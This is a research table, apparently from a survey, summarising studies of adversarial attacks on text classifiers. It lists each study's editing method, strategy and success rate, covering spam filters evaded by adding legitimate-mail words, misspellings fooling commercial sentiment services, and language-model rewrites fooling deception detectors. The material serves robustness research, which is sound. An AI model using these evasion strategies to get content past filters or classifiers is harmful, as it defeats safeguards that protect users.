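| Task and study | Freedom of editing | Strategy | Use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (Mozes and colleagues) | Replacing single words | Fairly close and common substitutes | Analysis of human attacks | 49% of labels flipped, but no test of an attack built on these habits |
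| Truth of personal stories (Pfründer and colleagues) | Rewriting the whole text | Changing details, emotion or apparent authenticity | Analysis of human attacks | 52% of labels flipped after removal of the least faithful rewrites |
| Truth of personal stories (Kleinberg and colleagues) | Rewriting by a language model | Using the signs that readers or the classifier rely on | Automated attack | Each version fooled only its intended judge |
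| Spam (Lowd and Meek) | Adding words | Words typical of legitimate mail | Automated attack and retraining | 9 to 59 words, found through queries, got half of the blocked spam through; retraining restored the filters |
| Sentiment of sentences (Potts and colleagues) | Writing freely or editing a real sentence | Workers' own ideas | Test and training data | An earlier model scored 56.8, compared with 72.2 to 79.7 on standard tests |
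| Google's sentiment and topic services (*Perturbations in the Wild*) | Respelling words | Misspellings from online texts | Automated attack | 80% success on sentiment and 93% on topics |
| Offensive messages (Dinan and colleagues) | Writing freely | Less profanity and more negation | Training data | Better on later attacks, worse on ordinary messages than training on ordinary messages |
| Question answering (Kaushik and colleagues) | Writing questions freely | More questions about numbers | Training data | Better on other attacks, usually worse on 12 varied datasets |
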